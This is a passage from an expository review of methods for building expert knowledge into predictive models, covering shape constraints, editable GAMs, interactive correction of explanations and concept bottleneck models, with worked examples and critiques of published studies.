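The doctor's figure dominates because it is more certain. If a hundred times as many records still give an estimate of 0.10, the uncertainty of that estimate shrinks to 0.003 and the combined estimate becomes 0.095. A prior of this kind has less influence as evidence accumulates. But if she gives a value zero probability, its probability stays at zero however much data supports it.

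Few experts would be willing to answer questions about hundreds of parameters, so *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for choosing the most useful questions to ask first. The model predicts a review's star rating from the words in it, with one weight per word. Under the prior, each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve around zero. An expert says whether a word is relevant, and the method treats her answer as additional data that is correct with some fixed probability.

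To choose the next word, the method works out how much each possible answer would change the model's predictions. It then averages over the answers it expects to get:

next word = the word with the largest expected value of Σ KL(new prediction for review i, old prediction for review i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method selects words to ask the analyst about whose weights are uncertain and affect many predictions, because an answer about a weight the data have already settled would change little.

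Daee and colleagues tested the method on Yelp restaurant reviews that contained 465 different words. They trained a model on 100 reviews, then compared asking a simulated expert with collecting more reviews as ways to improve it. The table shows the average number of expert answers or extra reviews needed to reduce the model's mean squared error from 1.204 to a given level.

| Target error | Answers, method chooses words | Answers, random words | Extra reviews, method chooses them | Extra reviews, random |
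|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.18 | 25 | 185 | 12 | 94 |
| 1.16 | 85 | 324 | 44 | 241 |

Twenty-five well-chosen answers were about as useful as 94 random reviews. The order of the questions mattered, since random questions took seven times as many answers to reach the same error.

However, the simulated expert's answers already reflected what more data would show, because they came from a model that Daee and colleagues had fitted to almost 3,000 other reviews. The gains are also small, as even the lowest error in the table is less than 4% below the starting point.

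Ten students and researchers marked each of 824 words and phrases from kitchen appliance reviews as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. Daee and colleagues then fed these answers to the model in different orders. The order the method chose worked better than a random one for all ten participants, and the difference was statistically significant from the first answer. This is decent evidence that the method chooses good questions, but weaker evidence of how a real interview would go, because the participants had answered everything in advance.

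### Never falling, curving and bounded

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. They can state such knowledge as a constraint on the shape of the model's function f:

- Monotonicity: f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a < b. The function never falls when x rises, though it may stay level. (For a decreasing effect, reverse the first sign.)
- Convexity: the slope of f never falls as x rises. A rising curve gets steeper or stays straight, and a falling one levels off or stays straight. A concave function does the opposite.
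- Bounds: f(x) always lies between a lower limit and an upper one.

If a model has several inputs, each condition applies to one of them while the others stay fixed. "Risk never falls with age" means that if the hospital raised the age in a patient's record and changed nothing else, the predicted risk would rise or stay the same. A young patient can still have a higher predicted risk than an old one if their other inputs differ.

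Isotonic regression is the classical way to impose monotonicity on a series of values. Suppose that the average risk scores in four age groups, from youngest to oldest, are 1, 3, 2 and 4. The method looks for the values closest to these, by squared error, that never fall:

1. The step from 1 to 3 is a rise, so nothing changes.
2. The step from 3 to 2 is a fall. The method replaces both values with their average, 2.5.
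3. It checks backwards. The first value, 1, is below 2.5, so it stays.
4. The step from 2.5 to 4 is a rise.

The result is 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, with a total squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Lowering the 3 to 2, or raising the 2 to 3, would also remove the fall, but the squared error would be 1. The backward check matters when an average drops below the score before it. If the scores had been 2.8, 3, 2 and 4, the average of 2.5 would be below 2.8, so the method would average all three to 2.6.

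The fitted curve is flat across the middle age groups because the data there contradicted the constraint, so the flat stretch does not show that age makes no difference in those groups.

### Hard constraints and penalties

Isotonic regression imposes a hard constraint, which the fitted values must satisfy. A penalty allows violations but increases the loss when they occur. For the same four scores, suppose that an algorithm minimises the squared error plus λ times the square of any fall. With λ = 1 the result is 1, 2.67, 2.33, 4, and with λ = 10 it is 1, 2.52, 2.48, 4. The fall shrinks as λ grows but never disappears. An analyst who is sure of the direction will want the hard constraint, while one who only expects it may prefer a penalty that strong data can outweigh.

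With continuous inputs, a hard constraint has to hold at infinitely many points. *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* (Poursanidis, Link and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of enforcing such constraints on polynomial models of manufacturing processes. The older method checks the constraints on a grid of 20 points per input. In one task, predicting how rough a metal surface will be after brushing, its models still violated one of the ten constraints on average, because a polynomial can violate a constraint between grid points. The newer method searches the whole range of inputs for violations, and its models violated none. Models trained by an automated tool on the data alone violated 7.8 of the ten on average, though often only in a very small region.

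Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, build hard constraints into a GAM. Their program assembles each shape function from cubic polynomial pieces by adding many small corrections, each of which reduces the remaining error. If the analyst asks for a falling curve, the program only accepts corrections that keep it falling, and it treats curvature in the same way. She can also require the pieces to join smoothly, so that the slope is defined everywhere. Economists and transport planners need the slope to work out how much one more minute or pound matters.

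Salvadé and Hillel tried this on about 81,000 trips in London, with a model that predicts whether a person walks, cycles, drives or takes public transport. The model adds up a total for each option and converts the four totals into probabilities that sum to one, so each probability depends on all four totals. If walking time affected every total, a longer walking time could lower the total for walking without lowering the probability of walking. Salvadé and Hillel therefore let walking time affect only the total for walking.

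Salvadé and Hillel required the curves for cost, travel time, transfers and congestion to be falling and convex. Convexity here means that an extra minute puts people off more on a ten-minute trip than on a three-hour one. The data for time spent on buses and trains did not fit this pattern, so they made those two curves concave instead. With all the constraints, the loss on test data rose only slightly, from 0.6734 to 0.6757. Most of the travel-time curves they show changed little. The cycling curve changed most, because without constraints it had not fallen consistently as trips got longer.

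The penalty approach works with networks of any design. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, fit a straight line to the network's current predictions for each input that should have a rising effect. They sort the cases by prediction and compare each step in the predictions with the corresponding step along the line. If the prediction rises by less than the line, the difference counts as a violation:

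training loss = squared error + λ × average squared violation

Salim and colleagues argue that the line provides an objective reference, which earlier penalties lacked. But it also changes what the penalty measures. Suppose the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 10 for inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never fall, but the fitted line rises by 2.8 per step, so the first two steps count as violations because they rise by only 1. If the predictions are instead 4, 3, 2 and 1, both they and the line fall at every step. After sorting by prediction, the two sequences match step for step and the penalty is zero. By the published formula, a network that had learned exactly the wrong direction could therefore avoid the penalty. This is a worse problem than the one Salim and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a straight line may be a poor reference for a curved effect.

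They tested the method on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago, with four networks and five inputs. For each of the 20 combinations, they report the best result from five values of λ. The error fell in 19 of them, by up to 36%. (They write that every combination improved, but their table shows one that got slightly worse.) These improvements are hard to trust because the errors vary so much. For one network and input, the error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 with λ = 0.2 and 21.0 with λ = 0.4. With this much variation, the best of five results will often beat a single run without a penalty, even if the penalty doesn't help.

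### Getting shapes out of experts

An engineer may not think of her knowledge as a set of inequalities. Poursanidis and colleagues use a procedure of three steps to help her state it:

1. Inspection: the analyst trains a model on the data alone and shows the expert graphs of how its output changes with one or two inputs, both near the data and far from them.
2. Specification: the expert says where the graphs contradict her experience and chooses suitable constraints from a menu of sketches.
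3. Integration: the analyst trains a new model with these constraints.

They repeat the steps, starting from the new model each time, until the expert finds nothing more to correct. The menu of constraints sometimes lacks one the expert needs. An earlier round of this work on the brushing process, for example, produced a "rebound" constraint, which limits how far a curve can rise again after it has fallen.

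Showing the expert a graph gives her something specific to object to, and an odd curve may remind her of a fact she would not have thought to mention. However, the knowledge she states this way is not independent of the model. The constraints collected from her are then used in a new round of training.

Poursanidis and colleagues tried the procedure on milling, in which a rotating tool cuts metal. They wanted to predict the cutting force and the roughness of the surface for three aluminium alloys, with 80 measurements for each combination. The inputs were the cutting speed, the feed per tooth and the friction coefficient of the tool's coating. After the first inspection, the expert supplied a set of constraints. At the second, the model's curve for friction did not have the expected shape. The team looked at the data and found that they conflicted with the constraints on friction. They decided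 that a single number could not capture how a coating behaves, so they dropped those constraints and let the data shape the curve. At the third inspection, the expert was satisfied. (The published settings still require convexity for every input, so the team seems to have dropped only some of the constraints on friction.)

Someone found the conflict by going back to the measurements. The procedure itself stops when the expert is satisfied with the model, so an expert with a mistaken belief will accept a model that reflects it.

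### What prostate cancer doctors expected

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, collected directions of effect from doctors and tested them on the records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The model used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. About three quarters of the men were.

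Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the inputs for which a majority agreed on the direction of the effect, and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine inputs for which an increase should never raise the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the blood level of a protein called PSA, and two grades of how abnormal the cells look.

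Vallon and colleagues trained an unconstrained ensemble of decision trees on about 68,000 patients, and it did not respect these directions. Its average prediction rose and fell erratically as tumour stage or PSA level increased, even at values that many patients had, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. With the nine constraints, the average prediction fell steadily. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that each had a 77% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died.

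Vallon and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training sets of between 100 and 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved predictions with 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference with more. To test whether the model was flexible enough to perform just as well under any constraints, they reversed all nine directions, forcing predicted survival to rise with age, stage and so on. Performance was significantly worse at every size, so the data support the doctors' directions as a group. The study did not reverse the directions one at a time, and a single wrong one might do too little damage to notice.

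### Whether experts accept the result

Matching a model to doctors' expectations should make them more willing to use it. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) tested this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, using rules for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability. They ran the same rule-learning program with and without constraints on the direction of effects, then asked experts how willing they would be to use the resulting rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

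The experts rated the rules but did not have to apply them, so their ratings are evidence about plausibility, not comprehensibility. Experts may also reject a rule for reasons other than a wrong direction of effect. Papagianni and van Leeuwen point out in *Discovering Rule Lists with Preferred Variables* that experts may distrust a rule that includes a variable only because of an accident in the data or in the way the program searched.

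Vallon and colleagues also asked doctors to choose, but got a different result. Six clinicians compared the constrained and unconstrained models on 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw a bar chart for each model showing the five inputs that contributed most to its prediction, calculated with a popular method called SHAP, and picked the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which shows no clear preference.

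The doctors chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that doctors can tell such models apart if the difference is large enough. The evidence is weak because the p-value is not far below 0.05 and each patient was seen by only one doctor.

The format of the explanations may be why constraints mattered to the experts who read rules and not to those who read bar charts, though the two studies differ in many other ways. The charts show how much each current value contributed, not what would happen if the value changed, and people in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues confused the two. A doctor looking at a single bar for PSA can't see that the model would have predicted better survival at a higher level. Any specialist would notice the problem in a written rule such as "high risk if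 PSA is below 4".

### How would the data reveal a wrong constraint?

A constraint can also build the analyst's mistake into the model. She is unlikely to notice it by looking at the curves, because they will show what she expected, so she has to compare the model with data. In ILP, a mistake may prevent the system from finding any rules, as when a system limited to chain rules tries to learn "sibling" without being given the relation "child". A numerical model will nearly always return some answer, so the analyst needs to look for signs that the constraint conflicts with the data.

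The most useful place to check a constraint is where it has changed the fit. In the isotonic example, the two middle age groups scored 3 and 2, and the method gave both 2.5. If each score came from one patient, and patients of the same age typically differ by about 1, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.4. A fall of 1 is well within chance, so the constraint has probably removed noise. If each score is the average of 50 patients, the standard error is 0.2 and the fall is five times that, so the constraint is almost certainly wrong for these patients. An analyst can check this by fitting the model with and without the constraint and testing whether the unconstrained version predicts new cases better in that range. She should use cases that played no part in choosing the constraint, or she may adopt a new shape because of chance variation in the old data.

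Similar overall accuracy is less reassuring. The two prostate models performed equally well with and without constraints, although their curves looked quite different, so overall accuracy could not show which curves were right. It also barely changes when a mistake affects few patients.

Such a test needs data, and a lack of data is often why the analyst wanted a constraint. If the hospital has treated nobody over 95, she can't check her assumptions about patients that old against its records. She can mark that part of the curve as her own assumption, so that the next analyst doesn't mistake it for a finding. A prior can't be tested there either, but elsewhere strong evidence can override it, so it is safer than a constraint when the expert could be wrong.

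A constraint that conflicts with the data can still be correct. Suppose a doctor requires that asthma never lower a model's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The hospital's records will conflict with this constraint however many patients they include, because asthma patients received extra treatment that lowered their death rate. The constraint makes the model worse at forecasting deaths under present treatment, but the doctor is right to keep it if the model is used to decide who needs that treatment.

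## How can analysts correct a model through its explanations?

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came out of a large research project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* how a rule-learning program in the project revealed the asthma pattern. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset the added risk.

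The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have corrected this, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else in the networks needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also get extra care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a linear formula. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

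### Redrawing a curve

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM to data on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 inputs and ten terms that each combine two inputs. The asthma graph shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, so a doctor who looks through the graphs will see the problem. She can then delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

In an invented example, asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's score and the other terms add up to −1.5. The total of −1.8 corresponds to a predicted 14% risk of death. Deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk to 18%, and changing its contribution to +0.3 raises it to 23%. Neither edit requires retraining or changes the other graphs.

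Editing a single graph is convenient, but it leaves related mistakes in the model. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause. An analyst who edited only the asthma graph would have missed both. Retraining without the asthma input might make things worse, because wheezing is also an input and could take over part of the pattern.

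The edit also does not measure how dangerous untreated asthma is. The records contain few patients whose outcomes could show this, so both 18% and 23% depend on the doctor's judgment.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such edits without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it, makes it rise steadily or deletes its effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which patients the edit affects.

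The team used it on the same pneumonia data with a doctor. They deleted the effect of asthma and called this edit conservative, since asthma should arguably raise the risk. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of someone 30 years younger. This could have been chance, since few patients were that old, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The doctor did not want to deny them care without good evidence that they were safer, so the team gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. However, among the 28 patients affected, the model now wrongly flagged two more survivors, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were women.

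Experts may also disagree about whether a curve needs correcting. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. The model scored people with no debt lower than people with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because he did not want the model to "punish people with no debt". Another left the curve alone, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

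GAM Changer records each edit with the reason for it, and lets users undo edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features can't guarantee that nobody will add a harmful bias. The history still helps later analysts, who could not otherwise tell which parts of a curve the model learned from patient data and which parts people edited.

### Building trees and arguing about examples

In interactive tree building, an older approach than editing a finished curve, the analyst takes part in the learning. The program shows how well each possible test would separate the cases at a node, and she picks one. She may reject the test that separates them best because it makes no medical sense. She can also cut off a branch or ask the program to finish it. BaobabView, listed in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), supports this approach. The analyst knows why she chose each test, but larger trees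 take more work.

Argument-based learning requires less of the expert, who explains individual examples, usually ones that the program has got wrong. She might say that a patient is at high risk because he is confused. The program must then find a rule for that patient that includes confusion among its conditions, though it may add others. If the rule also covers confused patients who were never in danger, the program shows her one of them and she refines her argument. Experts tend to find it easier to explain a case than to state a general rule, and each argument eliminates many rules that fit the data by accident.

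Both methods depend on a model made of readable tests or rules. A neural network has no readable test to cut or rule condition to require, so the analyst has to correct it by retraining.

### Predict, explain, correct, retrain

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call their version of this process explanatory interactive learning. Unlike a constraint fixed before training, it lets the analyst respond to what the model has actually learned. Each round goes as follows:

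1. The program picks a case, usually one that it expects to be informative.
2. The model predicts the answer, and an explanation tool marks the parts of the case that seem to have influenced it.
3. The analyst corrects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program adds her corrections to the training data and retrains the model.

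An analyst who saw only a model's answers would not notice if it was right for the wrong reason. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and in its training data every X-ray with a shadow on the lung, and no other, has a ward's stamp in the corner. The network's answers on these X-rays will be the same whether it uses the shadow, the stamp or both.

If the explanation highlights the stamp, the analyst marks it as irrelevant. The program then makes counterexamples by copying the X-ray, removing or altering the stamp, and keeping the diagnosis the same. A network that relies on the stamp will get these wrong, so retraining on them pushes it to use the shadow instead. This works with any type of model and any explanation tool that marks parts of the input.

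Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories, with a grey square added in a corner of each. The square's shade depended on the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, with the square's pixels randomised, raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it further.

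In this test, the program simulated the corrections instead of having a person mark squares. Teso and Kersting assumed that these corrections were always right and complete. The result shows that the network can learn from perfect corrections, but not that an analyst would supply them.

Corrections also had little effect on a model that was badly suited to the intended rule. In another test, on small coloured grids, two rules fitted every training example equally well, and Teso and Kersting gave corrections that favoured one or the other. The corrections moved a classifier biased towards using few inputs clearly towards the chosen rule, but they hardly changed one that spread its weight over many inputs.

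### A penalty on the wrong reasons

The other main mechanism changes the training objective and leaves the examples alone. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure how sensitive the model is to each input, meaning how much its output would change if the input changed slightly. They then penalise sensitivity to the inputs that an analyst has marked as irrelevant:

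loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × sensitivity)²

A is 1 for marked inputs and 0 for all others, and the sum runs over all inputs of all examples. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also has the usual small penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues define the sensitivity by adding up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities for all possible answers and taking the slope of that total with respect to the input.

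For the X-rays, let the first input be 1 if there is a shadow and −1 if there isn't, and let the second do the same for the stamp. A simple model calculates

z = w1 × shadow + w2 × stamp

and turns z into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With two possible answers, the sensitivity to the stamp works out as (1 − 2p) × w2. The table compares three models on a pneumonia patient who has both the shadow and the stamp, with the stamp marked as irrelevant and λ = 1. The last column gives the predicted probability for a patient from another ward, with a shadow and no stamp.

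| w1, w2 | Prediction error | Penalty | Total loss | Probability without the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1, 1 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 0.13 | 2.32 | 2.45 | 12% |

All three models have z = 2 for the first patient, so p is 0.88 and the prediction error is the same. The usual penalty on large weights would favour the second model, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Only the new penalty favours the first model, which is the one that works on the other ward.

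Ross and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, their network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. With every square marked as irrelevant, it got about 96% of the test images right, as did the same kind of network on ordinary digits.

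Marking every image takes time, but on a problem with coloured grids, the network switched rules after Ross and colleagues had marked about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to choose. Analysts normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out examples, but these probably contain the same false cue. Ross and colleagues suggest making the penalty roughly as large as the prediction error. If the penalty is much larger, the network fails to learn the training labels and does no better than guessing.

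They also have a method for analysts who can't say in advance what is irrelevant. The program trains a network, marks the inputs it relied on most, and trains a second network that is penalised for using them. It repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits with squares, the second network did as well as one trained on ordinary digits. Choosing among a few networks is much less work than marking a thousand images, although the expert still has to recognise which one relies on the right inputs.

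Ross and colleagues collected their marks before training, but the penalty can also be used in the interactive loop. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) treats the marks as user feedback and lists the penalty as one of several ways to give that feedback to the model.

### Correcting a named concept

Marking pixels works for a stamp in a corner, but a doctor may object to something with no fixed place in the image. She might think that the network has misjudged whether a mole has an irregular border. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, let her correct that judgment directly. They calculate the answer in two steps:

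concepts c = g(input)

answer y = f(c)

The first part, g, is usually a deep network that gives each named concept a score from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The second part, f, is often a simple linear formula, and its only inputs are the concept scores. Training requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answer.

Suppose that a model tells two species of sparrow apart with this invented formula:

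score = 2 × striped chest − 1.5 × warm-coloured chest − 0.5

A positive score means a Savannah sparrow and a negative score a Le Conte's sparrow. If the network detects neither feature, the score is −0.5 and the answer is Le Conte's. If a birdwatcher can see the stripes and changes "striped chest" from 0 to 1, the score rises to 1.5 and the answer changes to Savannah. This correction, called an intervention, fixes the answer for one bird but doesn't change the network, so the same mistake will recur on the next similar photograph unless someone retrains g.

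### Leakage

An intervention makes sense only if a concept score measures the concept it is named after. With leakage, the scores also carry information about things other than the named concepts. Suppose the two parts of the sparrow model are trained together, and the network detects a useful difference in beak shape, which is not among the concepts. It can encode this difference by giving striped birds of one species a score of 0.83 for "striped chest" and striped birds of the other 0.97. A person reads both scores as "stripes present", but the formula learns to use the gap between them to help identify the species.

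The explanation is then incomplete, since the answer depends partly on the beak. Corrections also become unreliable. If the birdwatcher sees 0.83 and changes it to 1 because the stripes are obvious, she makes the concept's value more accurate but may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

One remedy is to train f separately on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use information hidden in the decimals of the scores. Another is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which leaves much less room for such information.

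### Do corrections help the people who make them?

Koh and colleagues showed that interventions improve a model's answers, but they used a program to replace wrong concepts with the true ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the interventions. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions with the help of a model that used 22 concepts and was right on 70% of the images. In the other, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestion, others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, and others could change the concepts with sliders.

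The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. Those who intervened were right about as often as those who did not (78.6% against 78.0%), but with 12 people only a very large difference would have shown up. All the doctors had the model's help, so the study also can't show whether they did better with it than they would have alone.

In blackjack, seeing the concepts did improve play. With an accurate model, people who saw only the suggested move chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for people who also saw the concepts. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall effect was just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement). Intervening brought no significant further gain, and fewer than half of those who could intervene did so.

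In most groups, people's interventions made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model does not weigh the concepts as people do. Leakage or experimentation would have a similar effect. About two thirds of the interventions in blackjack were small or repeated adjustments, which suggests that players were exploring the model instead of correcting it.

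Participants' ratings of the explanations provide little evidence about any of this. The questionnaire has a maximum score of 1, and 0.68 is an average result. The doctors' ratings averaged 0.68, with almost no difference between those who had intervened and those who had not. Blackjack players with the accurate model gave 0.78 if they had seen concepts and 0.74 if they had seen no explanation. The players who saw no explanation were probably rating the whole experience.

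Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 people in two studies. One asked people to spot fraudulent emails from concepts such as "time pressure", and the other asked them to tell the two species of sparrow apart. Each model used six concepts. The experimenters chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten, and assigned people at random to one of four kinds of support:

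| Support | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none for emails, but only the two with concepts were for sparrows. In both studies, adding concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the model's answer alone, whether or not people could change the concepts.

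Bogani and colleagues still conclude that interaction helps under the right conditions. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than that of the group with only the model's answer (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because people who choose to interact may already be more careful, and excluding the others undoes the random assignment. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but care may matter more with an unfamiliar bird, where looking closely at the picture reveals the answer.

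The interactive group was more confident about sparrows than the group without support, but the concepts did not increase trust in the model. In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer. They had seen the model misread an email or miss a striped chest, so their lower rating may have been justified.

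### Thirty-three thousand concepts

Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model, Steerling-8B. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes the model, which has 8.4 billion parameters and passes its calculations through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. At each step the model calculates how active every concept is, and a user can change any of these values. Gurnee and colleagues similarly changed Claude's answers by swapping "spider" for "ant", but they had to find the directions for those words after training, whereas Steerling-8B's concepts are named from the start.

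The study concludes in its subtitle that "mechanistic methods cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". A model may contain the right information and still give a wrong answer, and an analyst who has a control for each concept still has to work out which one to use. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. A doctor facing a thousand times as many would need a program to propose the few worth checking, and her correction would then depend on that program too.

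### Wrong corrections

People who correct a model also make mistakes. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, people changed 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. The model got most concepts right, so the lower rate can still produce more changes. Each person made about seven changes to the 60 concept values they saw, and a rough calculation from these averages suggests that more than half of the changes replaced a value that agreed with the official label. Some of these people were probably experimenting, and whether an email conveys "time pressure" is debatable. Still, retraining the model on every change as if it were a correction might well have made it worse at identifying concepts.

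Some methods partly protect a model from mistaken feedback. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the people who supply them are not experts. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty instead of removing the marked inputs, so that strong evidence could outweigh a mistaken mark. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank that questions its user when a new example seems to contradict an earlier one. The user can then withdraw or relabel either example. The paper also proposes letting the user explain the difference, for instance by pointing out that some property is much larger in one example. This catches inconsistent feedback, but Frank will never question a user who is consistently wrong.

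### Corrections that change only the explanation

An analyst, however skilled, can correct only what the explanation shows. Ross and colleagues built a dataset in which each case combined four measurements of a flower with thirty of a tumour. The network's accuracy dropped from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test, so it relied on them. In an example from this dataset, LIME, the tool that Teso and Kersting used for their explanations, picked out only one input as important, a tumour measurement. An analyst with that explanation would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements. The slopes that Ross and colleagues use did reveal the flower measurements.

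Slopes can mislead too, because they describe only very small changes. Suppose the X-ray network's output jumps when the stamp input passes zero and is flat on either side. The input is always −1 or 1, so the slope is zero for every patient and so is the penalty, even though the stamp may determine the diagnosis. In the digit experiment, a test with random squares showed that the network had stopped relying on them. Checking only that the explanation no longer highlighted the squares would not have shown this.

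People tend to judge a model by its explanation. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a model learning to classify small images. The images and predictions were the same each time, but the explanations differed. When the highlighted pixels came to match the correct rule, 65% of the students believed that the model had learned it, compared with 12% when the pixels did not.

A GAM is safer in this respect because it calculates its predictions from its graphs, so redrawing the asthma curve changes the predicted risk. For a network, the analyst can add or remove the stamp on X-rays she has not used for training and see whether the diagnosis changes.

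## How much performance do comprehensibility and constraints cost?

When the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, it included a chart that placed types of model along a smooth curve, with the best predictors the hardest to explain. Mathematics partly supports this trade-off. An analyst who requires a model to be short, or requires that predicted risk never fall with age, rules out some of the models an algorithm could have chosen. The best remaining model can't fit the training data better than the best model overall, and it may fit them worse. But this argument doesn't show how much worse, and it doesn't apply to new cases, where a model chosen from fewer options sometimes predicts better.

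The best-known reply is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and points out that DARPA's chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. She writes that neural networks and other complex models often predict no better on such data than short lists of rules or linear formulas, once the analyst has prepared the inputs well.

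One of her examples is a learned model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- IF the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list has similar rates of true and false alarms to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors and is used in US courts. The comparison is a weaker test of the trade-off than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is also more relevant.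 Entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data.

A long model can also lose accuracy in use. If clerks mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

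Rudin also argues that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses what people learn by reading a model. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found in this project were themselves sparse, though an analyst could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

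Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work, from both people and computers. The program that produced the three rules looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases, so λ sets how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up for a shorter model. Searching all possible lists would take impossibly long, so the program needs mathematical shortcuts to finish. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

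### Many good models

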